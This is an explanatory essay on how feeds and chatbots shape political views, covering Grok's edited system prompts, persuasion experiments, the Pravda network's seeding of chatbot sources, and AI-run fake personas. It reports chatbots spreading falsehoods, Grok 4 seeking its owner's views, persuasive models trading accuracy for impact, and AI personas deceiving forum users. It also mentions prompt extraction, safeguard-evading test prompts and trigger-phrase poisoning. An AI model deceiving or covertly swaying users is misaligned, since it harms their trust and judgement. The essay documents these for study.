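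The effect was tiny. When Facebook showed users fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the drop in positive words amounts to one fewer for every five people. When Facebook showed users fewer negative posts instead, they used slightly fewer negative words and slightly more positive ones.

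Detecting an effect this small requires an enormous sample. A change in emotional language is also a weak measure of mood, because someone who sees fewer birthday posts will probably write fewer congratulations without feeling any sadder. When positive posts disappeared, users wrote about 3% fewer words in total, a larger change than the one in emotional language.

The dispute over consent continued after interest in the result had faded. The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up. Cornell's ethics board decided that it was not responsible for the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish the paper and noted that a private company did not have to follow the federal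 rules on research with human subjects. But Verma was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

The outcry may have helped persuade Facebook to set up an ethical review of its research. But according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, some critics think companies simply stopped talking about such experiments in public. A company that tests two versions of a ranking changes what people see in much the same way, whether or not it publishes the results. Hancock later worked with Piccardi on the re-ranking experiment, whose participants had all agreed to take part.

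### Intention, elections and the feed since 2023

The X experiment measured the effect of the ranking, so its results can't show why the ranking favoured conservative posts. Elon Musk had bought the company the autumn before the experiment, and he endorsed Trump in July 2024, about ten months after the experiment ended. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners.

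Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the shift is probably a by-product of competition for attention. In comments collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he says the system promotes whatever engages people, which in that time and place happened to be more conservative content. The much higher number of likes in the ranked feed fits this view but does not rule out a deliberate tilt, because a ranking could favour both popular posts and one political side.

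The experiment also provides no evidence that X decided an election. It took place more than a year before the 2024 presidential vote, and nobody measured how the participants voted. The shift seems to have been concentrated among people who were already open to conservative views, many of whom might have voted the same way anyway. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study does not show "massive manipulation". But Laspra noted that about 21% of American adults say they use X, including many journalists and politicians who carry its topics into other media, so small shifts on the platform could affect people who never use it.

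The sample limits the conclusions too. The participants were about 50 years old on average, 78% were white and 58% had a degree. All of them used X regularly, and the effect is probably smaller among people who rarely look at it. The direction of the effect could also be different in another country. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, suggests that when a ranking plays down traditional media, the loudest voices take their place, and these need not be conservative everywhere.

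X has since replaced the ranking that the researchers tested. In January 2026 the company published the code for a new version, built on technology from Grok-1, an early model in the family behind X's chatbot, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Part of the new version uses the last 128 posts a person engaged with to find similar posts from accounts they don't follow, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Gauthier and colleagues describe how the earlier feed introduced users to new activists. The new version could speed this up or make it depend more on what a user already likes.

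Musk has announced two more models, one to better predict how long someone will look at a post and another to find posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that this could help detailed explanations, but that an outrageous claim can hold attention just as well. The published code can show which responses the ranking rewards, but not which political side benefits, because that also depends on what people post and how others react. Finding out would take another experiment on real users, which outsiders can now run without X's permission because Piccardi and colleagues have released the code for their extension.

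## Grok and other chatbots as sources of news

X's users can also ask questions of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the site, instead of reading the feed. In 2025 many were asking it to settle their arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok gives one answer, where a feed shows posts by many people who may disagree, and readers can't easily tell what shaped that answer.

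One influence on a chatbot's answers is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of every user's message. The model processes the instructions, the question and any web pages it has looked up as one long text, and bases its reply on all of it. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but an employee can edit the system prompt in minutes. The edit affects everyone who asks a question, and most of them never see it.

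### Unauthorised edits and an owner's complaints

In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee at xAI for changing the prompt without approval, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

On 14 May, Grok spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, for public review.

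People noticed the May edit because it affected Grok's replies in unrelated conversations. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked like ordinary answers, and the edit might have lasted much longer.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Grok then posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised but blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, not the language model itself. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes the company as saying that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic,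 extremist content* reports that one of the instructions behind the incident described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

Outsiders could read the "politically incorrect" line because xAI had published it, but they had no similar way to check the company's account of the upstream code. This matters because a published prompt may not include everything that other software adds to a conversation.

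When users asked the next model, Grok 4, what it thought about a controversial subject, it searched X for Musk's opinions, apparently without anyone having asked it to. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found a meme about the earlier scandal and answered "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025), the company added an instruction to reason independently of anything Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said.

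Other changes followed Musk's public complaints. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's concerns, as New England Public Media (2025) reports. This is a better example of covert influence than the Hitler posts, because a user who had not seen the first answer would have no reason to suspect a change.

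### Replaying the old instructions

The New York Times tested how much the edits mattered by giving Grok the system prompts xAI had used at different times and asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. This method largely separates the effect of the instructions from that of the model's training.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper as saying that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A short instruction can therefore change many answers without letting its author control precisely how they change.

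One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose with the prompt from May, but named the left with the prompt from 6 July. Between those dates, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for telling a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

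xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. That suggests the slant on X came mainly from the system prompt. The Times measured only what Grok wrote, however, and nobody has measured whether the edits changed the opinions of people who read it.

### Three ways for a slant to get in

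A chatbot's answers depend on its training, its instructions and the sources it looks up. During training, a model first learns to imitate a huge collection of text, so it can pick up whatever views are common there. Developers then reward some answers over others, often using human ratings, and the raters' preferences can add their own slant. Outsiders usually can't inspect the text or the ratings, so they have to look for patterns in the finished model's answers.

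Outsiders can read a chatbot's system prompt if the company publishes it. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that did so, according to a Verge article reproduced in techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. People have also tricked chatbots into revealing their instructions, which gives outsiders a rough way to check what a company publishes.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. They often link to the pages they used, so the influence of search results is the easiest for an ordinary user to check. But the links do not show which pages the chatbot found and did not use, or whether someone planted material for it to find, as the Pravda network of propaganda sites does.

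Searches seem to have had a large effect in a test before the American midterm elections in November 2026. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

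Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit; the last three have content partnerships with OpenAI. Grok searched for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT-6.1 Sol searched for healthcare and abortion and sometimes overlooked the Republican candidate.

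When Parikh turned off web search for a sample of 30 races, Grok declined to choose in 27, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). This fits the idea that its preferences came from its searches. But without web search, Grok may have had too little information about the candidates to recommend anyone.

The percentages also make the slant look stronger than it may be. If a model scores every Democrat 51 out of 100 and every Republican 49, it will pick the Democrat in every race when forced to choose. The 92% and 97% figures measure how consistently each model leaned, but give little indication of how strongly. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used an interface for software developers, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. The consumer versions of both chatbots did decline at first, but Parikh got similar recommendations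 from them with simple changes to the wording.

Parikh was more concerned about vaguer questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. A user who asks that has not requested a recommendation, so has less reason to expect one. Such a slant does not have to come from an owner with a political aim. The OpenAI model leaned at least as consistently as Grok, and the test provides no evidence that anyone had instructed it to.

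Convovo's researchers also found extra instructions, hidden from users, in some of their requests to Grok. More than a year after xAI promised to publish its prompts, outsiders still could not be sure they were reading everything Grok received. The company, now called SpaceXAI, did not respond in time to a request for comment, according to Сизов (2026) in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*.

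### How persuasive a chatbot can be

The largest experiments on chatbot persuasion used models that researchers had openly told to argue for one side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that no chatbot had tried to persuade.

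Talking with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word argument it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Tailoring the arguments to a person's views and background added only about 0.4 points. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had refined them differently after the initial training. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than moral appeals or storytelling did.

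Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Recommender systems choose posts in a similar way, but they usually predict clicks instead of changed opinions. The method raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without having to bypass a big developer's safeguards.

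The more persuasive models and prompts also tended to be less accurate. The researchers used their results to estimate the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt and training.

| | Average chatbot in the experiments | Most persuasive combination (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
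| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives the number of inaccurate claims in a typical conversation:

5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 and 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

The most persuasive chatbot would therefore make about seven times as many inaccurate claims. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

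Rand also worked with Hause Lin and colleagues on an experiment that Nature published in December 2025. Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron says the larger effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

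Someone who rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 on this scale still clearly prefers the other candidate. The American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, though they might matter more where many voters are undecided. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

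Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to stick to facts, but in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The same instruction can therefore produce different amounts of misinformation, depending on which side the model argues for.

Models have kept improving since then, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) claims that they are now more persuasive than human experts. But in all of these experiments, researchers recruited people to take part in the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee and required only two exchanges. Most stayed longer, for seven exchanges on average, which suggests that they found the discussion interesting. Still, they had signed up for a survey, and the researchers question how many people would otherwise choose to spend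 nine minutes debating policy with a machine. Outside an experiment, voters also hear opposing arguments and can end the conversation whenever they like.

### When nobody mentions the bias

Participants in Lin's experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), but Grok's users had no such warning. Other experiments are closer to what Grok's users experienced because the researchers hid the chatbot's bias until the end.

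In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The bias came from hidden instructions added to each message, which worked much like a system prompt. Participants first used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine.

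Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more favourable to conservative topics than those who used the neutral one. Their odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high (coefficient 0.98, e^0.98 ≈ 2.7). Even the neutral chatbot moved people in both parties towards liberal positions on some topics. Developers who want to remove a slant therefore have to decide what counts as neutral, and an answer that seems balanced to them may still push people one way.

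Participants then played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After discussing their plans with the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The chatbots influenced people who noticed the bias about as much as those who did not, though people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

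These were strong effects from an old model, but the conditions made strong effects more likely. Few people have firm opinions about covenant marriage, and participants had nothing at stake when they changed an imaginary budget. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted.

A chatbot can influence people who only want help with their writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that suggested arguments for one side changed what they wrote and how they answered a survey afterwards.

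Mor Naaman, who worked on that experiment, and other colleagues later tested more political subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* On a scale from 1 to 5, people who received biased suggestions for completing their sentences ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who received none. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the shift included people who had not accepted a single suggestion. About three quarters of those who received AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and a disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

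A more specific warning may work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. Fisher and colleagues found no such protection among people who noticed a bias themselves, but they did not randomly assign who noticed it, so those people may have differed from the others in ways that hid the benefit.

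Warning people that a chatbot is biased can protect them if it is slanted, but it can also lead them to dismiss a chatbot that is accurate. ChatGPT was defending the consensus among academic economists, so distrust of it made people harder to correct.

### Slant and ordinary mistakes

Chatbots also get the news wrong without favouring anyone. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. The study did not include Grok.

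AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was missing, misleading or incorrect in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. An accurate answer with a badly chosen source could count towards the 45%, so that figure is not the share of answers that were false.

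Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If the journalists assessed equal numbers from each assistant, the other three averaged about 35%:

(4 × 45 − 76) / 3 ≈ 35

The EBU noted some improvement since an earlier BBC study, and the models have changed again since 2025. Public broadcasters have an interest in the result because chatbots compete with their websites for readers, but the broadcasters are also well placed to judge whether an answer misrepresents their own reporting.

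A chatbot's error rate alone doesn't show whether it favors one side. Suppose that a chatbot gets 20 out of 100 answers about two candidates wrong. If ten mistakes flatter each candidate, neither gains much, but the error rate would be the same if all 20 flattered one of them. A chatbot could also make no mistakes but mention only one candidate's achievements, much as the Omegas' news channels persuaded viewers with accurate reports. To detect that, researchers have to compare what the chatbot leaves out about each candidate, or ask it matching questions about both.

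### How many people a slant could reach

Most people still get their news from sources other than chatbots. In 2025, 7% of people who read news online used AI assistants for it, according to Reuters Institute figures quoted by the EBU. Among those under 25, the figure was 15%. Сизов reports that in October 2026, Pew found that 8% of Americans were using chatbots for information about the midterms. Most of these users wanted to know where the candidates stood on the issues.

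Grok's share of this audience is probably small. The Blaze's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* gives it 2.4% of the worldwide web traffic to AI chatbots in 2026, compared with 53.9% for ChatGPT and 27.9% for Gemini. These shares make it possible to compare the effect of the same slant in different chatbots. Suppose that 8% of a million voters consult a chatbot, that they divide between chatbots in the same proportions as the web traffic, and that a slant changes the vote of one user in 50. The number of changed votes would be:

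- for Grok, 1,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.024 / 50 ≈ 38
- for ChatGPT, 1,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.539 / 50 ≈ 862

The one-in-50 figure is invented. Website traffic is also a poor measure of Grok's audience, because many people use Grok inside X, where its public replies reach people who never asked it anything. Even so, a subtle slant in the most popular chatbot could matter far more than an obvious one in Grok.

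## The Pravda network and AI-run fake personas

Outsiders who can't edit a chatbot's instructions can still try to influence its answers by planting material for it to find. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Outsiders can also use language models to run large numbers of fake personas that talk to real people. Both methods are influence operations, organised attempts to sway the public while hiding who is behind them.

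### Websites with hardly any readers

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Software copies material from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels, translates it and posts it across the network, which does no reporting of its own.

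The most widely quoted figure for the network's output comes from American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, an American nonprofit, counted 97 sites and sampled ten of them, which published an average of 213.4 articles each in 48 hours. A year contains 182.5 such periods, so the whole network would publish about

213.4 × 97 × 182.5 ≈ 3.8 million articles a year

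The project's figure of "more than 3.6 million" articles is a rounded projection from ten sites, each sampled for two days in early 2025, but NewsGuard then presented it as the output for 2024. The Serbian-language site alone published more than half of the sampled articles, and without it the estimate would fall to 2.0 million. The sample missed the American site, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. Adding that site would raise the estimate to 9.0 million.

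Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function and often scroll badly. The American Sunlight Project concluded that their most likely audience was software, such as search engine crawlers and programs that collect text for training language models. It called this tactic "LLM grooming".

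The evidence for that purpose is suggestive, but almost all website owners want search engines to find their sites, and a badly made site with few readers may have tried and failed to attract more. The project itself also suggested that the network might be flooding the internet so that other sites pick up its stories, or making claims more believable by showing them to people in several places.

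Other Russian operators have been more explicit about wanting to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions, describe plans for Wikipedia-style sites and fake think tanks to shape what chatbots say, according to a Bloomberg investigation republished by Jewish World Review. The Pravda network appears to have a different operator, so these plans don't establish the network's purpose.

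### Two routes into an answer

A planted page can affect a chatbot's answers within hours of publication if the chatbot finds it in a live web search. The effect ends when the developer blocks the site or the search engine ranks it lower. Companies already pay specialists to get their pages into chatbot answers, a service called generative engine optimisation. Miller's *AI Manipulation* counts more than 50 firms that offer it.

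Claims can also reach chatbots through training data, but more slowly. Crawlers copy pages into archives such as Common Crawl, and developers filter the text and train new models on what remains. A claim that passes the filters can appear in a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot does not search the web, with no link to its source. The claim is also harder to remove, because the model does not store it in one place where a developer could delete it.

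DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported in 2025 that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda pages as sources. Pravda's content can then reach chatbots through Wikipedia in both ways, since models train on Wikipedia and chatbots often look things up there.

### One answer in three or one in twenty

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. All ten repeated some of the claims. The following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots and found far fewer false answers.

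| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 45 (15 claims, each worded three ways) | 13 (each asked eight times per chatbot) |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8% |

The two studies differ much less on links than on false claims. One of NewsGuard's three question wordings was neutral, and another assumed that the claim was true. The third imitated a user trying to produce misinformation, and sometimes included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Two thirds of the answers therefore came from questions that pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. The company did not publish all its prompts, so outsiders can't work out the misinformation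 rate for neutral questions alone.

Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard's report and wrote three about widely debunked claims and five about details too obscure for anyone to have debunked. They collected 32 answers to each question. The number that linked to the network depended heavily on the type of question:

- widely debunked claims: 0 of 96
- NewsGuard's questions: 14 of 160, or 9%
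- obscure details: 20 of 160, or 12.5%

The same chatbots could therefore have produced any rate from zero to 12.5%, depending on the mix of questions. The 9% rate on NewsGuard's questions is fairly close to the 12.4% NewsGuard found.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the search results. If only Pravda sites have described a secret laboratory, a chatbot that searches for it will find them, whether or not anyone planned this. They argue that successful grooming would also have affected answers on well-covered topics. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. But about a third of the other answers with such links presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it undeserved credibility.

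Data voids and deliberate planting can occur together. A newly invented story starts in a void because no journalist has yet had a reason to deny it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But a network that republishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them. Blocking Pravda's sites would help in either case, while reliable reporting on obscure claims would also protect against future networks.

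A data void can close quickly. In November 2025, Alena Radina of the University of Technology Sydney put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). NewsGuard's report may have helped by publishing a denial that search engines could find.

Later tests have had a similar range of results. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. The claims, which one of the researchers called "lurid" according to Euronews (2026), included one that Ukraine used the remains of dead soldiers in meat products. Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* reports that the models rejected the claims in 52% of answers and used the group's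 material in ways that could spread its propaganda in 16.6%. In another 30.9%, they discussed the topic without disclosing that the information came from a sanctioned source. OpenAI replied that the model Demos tested had been available only to developers and was no longer in use.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, reported a much higher figure of 57%. This is how often answers about global conflicts cited state-aligned media, whether or not they repeated anything false, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). By contrast, the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited Pravda sites in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

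To find out how often ordinary users encounter the network's claims, researchers would need a representative sample of the questions people really ask. AI companies have records of those questions, and Alyukov and colleagues want the companies to publish summaries.

### From web archive to model

Live search probably explains most of what the 2025 tests found. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported in *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) that the Common Crawl web archive held only 37 articles from the network in November 2024. A year later it held roughly 40,000 from the English-language site. Chatbots tested in spring 2025 could therefore have learned little from Pravda pages in that archive, although developers also collect text in other ways.

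If one of the archive's monthly crawls held 2 billion pages and included all 40,000 of these, they would make up only one page in 50,000, but their share of the pages about a particular rumour could be far higher.

A page archived by Common Crawl doesn't always end up in a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large model, the opening sentences of known articles to see whether it would continue them word for word. The model almost exactly reproduced an article about Ukrainian laboratories from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which Common Crawl had copied at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages. Some Chinese propaganda sites were safe to ignore because Common Crawl had saved only empty pages from them. Those sites loaded their text with a script that its crawler does not run.

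The Llama model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test can't show whether newer models have learned from them. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but that is simpler than making them present a story as true when many other pages contradict it.

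Stronger evidence that the training route works comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matching passages in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them.

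Waight and colleagues then trained an older Llama model further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The model had seen little Chinese text before, which probably made it easier to influence. The researchers think this kind of influence has so far been unintentional, because the state wrote the articles for human readers, but that governments now have a reason to do it on purpose.

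The risk is greatest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media account for up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Developers can remove known propaganda before training, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for Pravda sites. But *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey et al., 2026) examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist missed most pages supporting Russian propaganda, because such pages also appeared on mainstream sites. A language model that reads each page can catch more, but smaller models often mistook articles about a claim for articles endorsing it.

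### A crowd with one author

Fake accounts can approach people directly, whereas planted pages reach them only when they ask a relevant question. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities and pursue a shared goal. Each agent would remember past conversations, vary its wording and adapt to people's reactions. The agents could work across several platforms with little human supervision.

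The main danger is a false impression of public agreement. Suppose 40 people in a discussion are evenly divided, and someone adds 20 fake accounts to one side. That side's apparent share rises from 50% to 67% (40 of 60). Even if every comment were polite and accurate, readers would be wrong about how many people hold the opinion. The agents could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work best.

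Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are possible but depend on how platforms and governments respond. They compare the threat with the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits of human labour. But ten times as many posts would achieve little if the same 1% saw them. To reach more users, the agents would have to join communities where people already talk to each other.

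### What known operations achieved

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a second model to estimate the other person's age, gender and politics from their past posts, so that the first could tailor its argument. The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told users in April 2025.

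According to a draft of the results, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. This is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind, because people on this forum had asked for counterarguments and a delta may partly be a courtesy. The researchers also checked the comments before posting them, so the accounts were not fully autonomous. The test is better evidence that AI accounts can take part in an ordinary community for months without its members realising. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers agreed not to publish the study, which had caused much the same dispute about consent as Facebook's experiment on emotions.

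In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state. The documents outline a system that profiles people from their social media posts and creates personas to influence them. They mention work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such operations. The documents may exaggerate what the system does, and nobody has published a measurement of how many people its personas reached or persuaded.

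AI developers can see more of an operation because operators type their plans into the developers' systems. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each persona should like or share a post. This is close to what Schroeder and colleagues describe, but none of the content went viral.

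In August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write comments in English and German and to remove signs that the author spoke Russian, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Російський слід у ChatGPT*. The comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank with an address in Israel, whose "sovereignty index" praised Russia and criticised Western countries. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of real academic work, including one on migration attributed to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

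The operation's posts reached few people, but its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each. OpenAI placed the operation in category 3 of the six-category Breakout Scale, for operations that spread across several platforms and occasionally reach a real audience. One of the German channels was called "Lahme Ente" ("Lame Duck"), and NDR's analysis of the German Pravda site lists a Telegram account of the same name among the site's sources. If they are the same channel, text from ChatGPT may have gone through Telegram to a site that other chatbots search.

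Libertatea's *OpenAI a blocat o rețea de conturi ChatGPT din Rusia* notes that the operators' use of ChatGPT helped investigators identify the whole network. An operator who runs a downloadable model on private computers leaves no usage records with the developer. AI developers' reports may therefore miss the more careful operations, so the generally low reach of the operations they describe does not show that all operations fail.

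### Defences and their cost to anonymity

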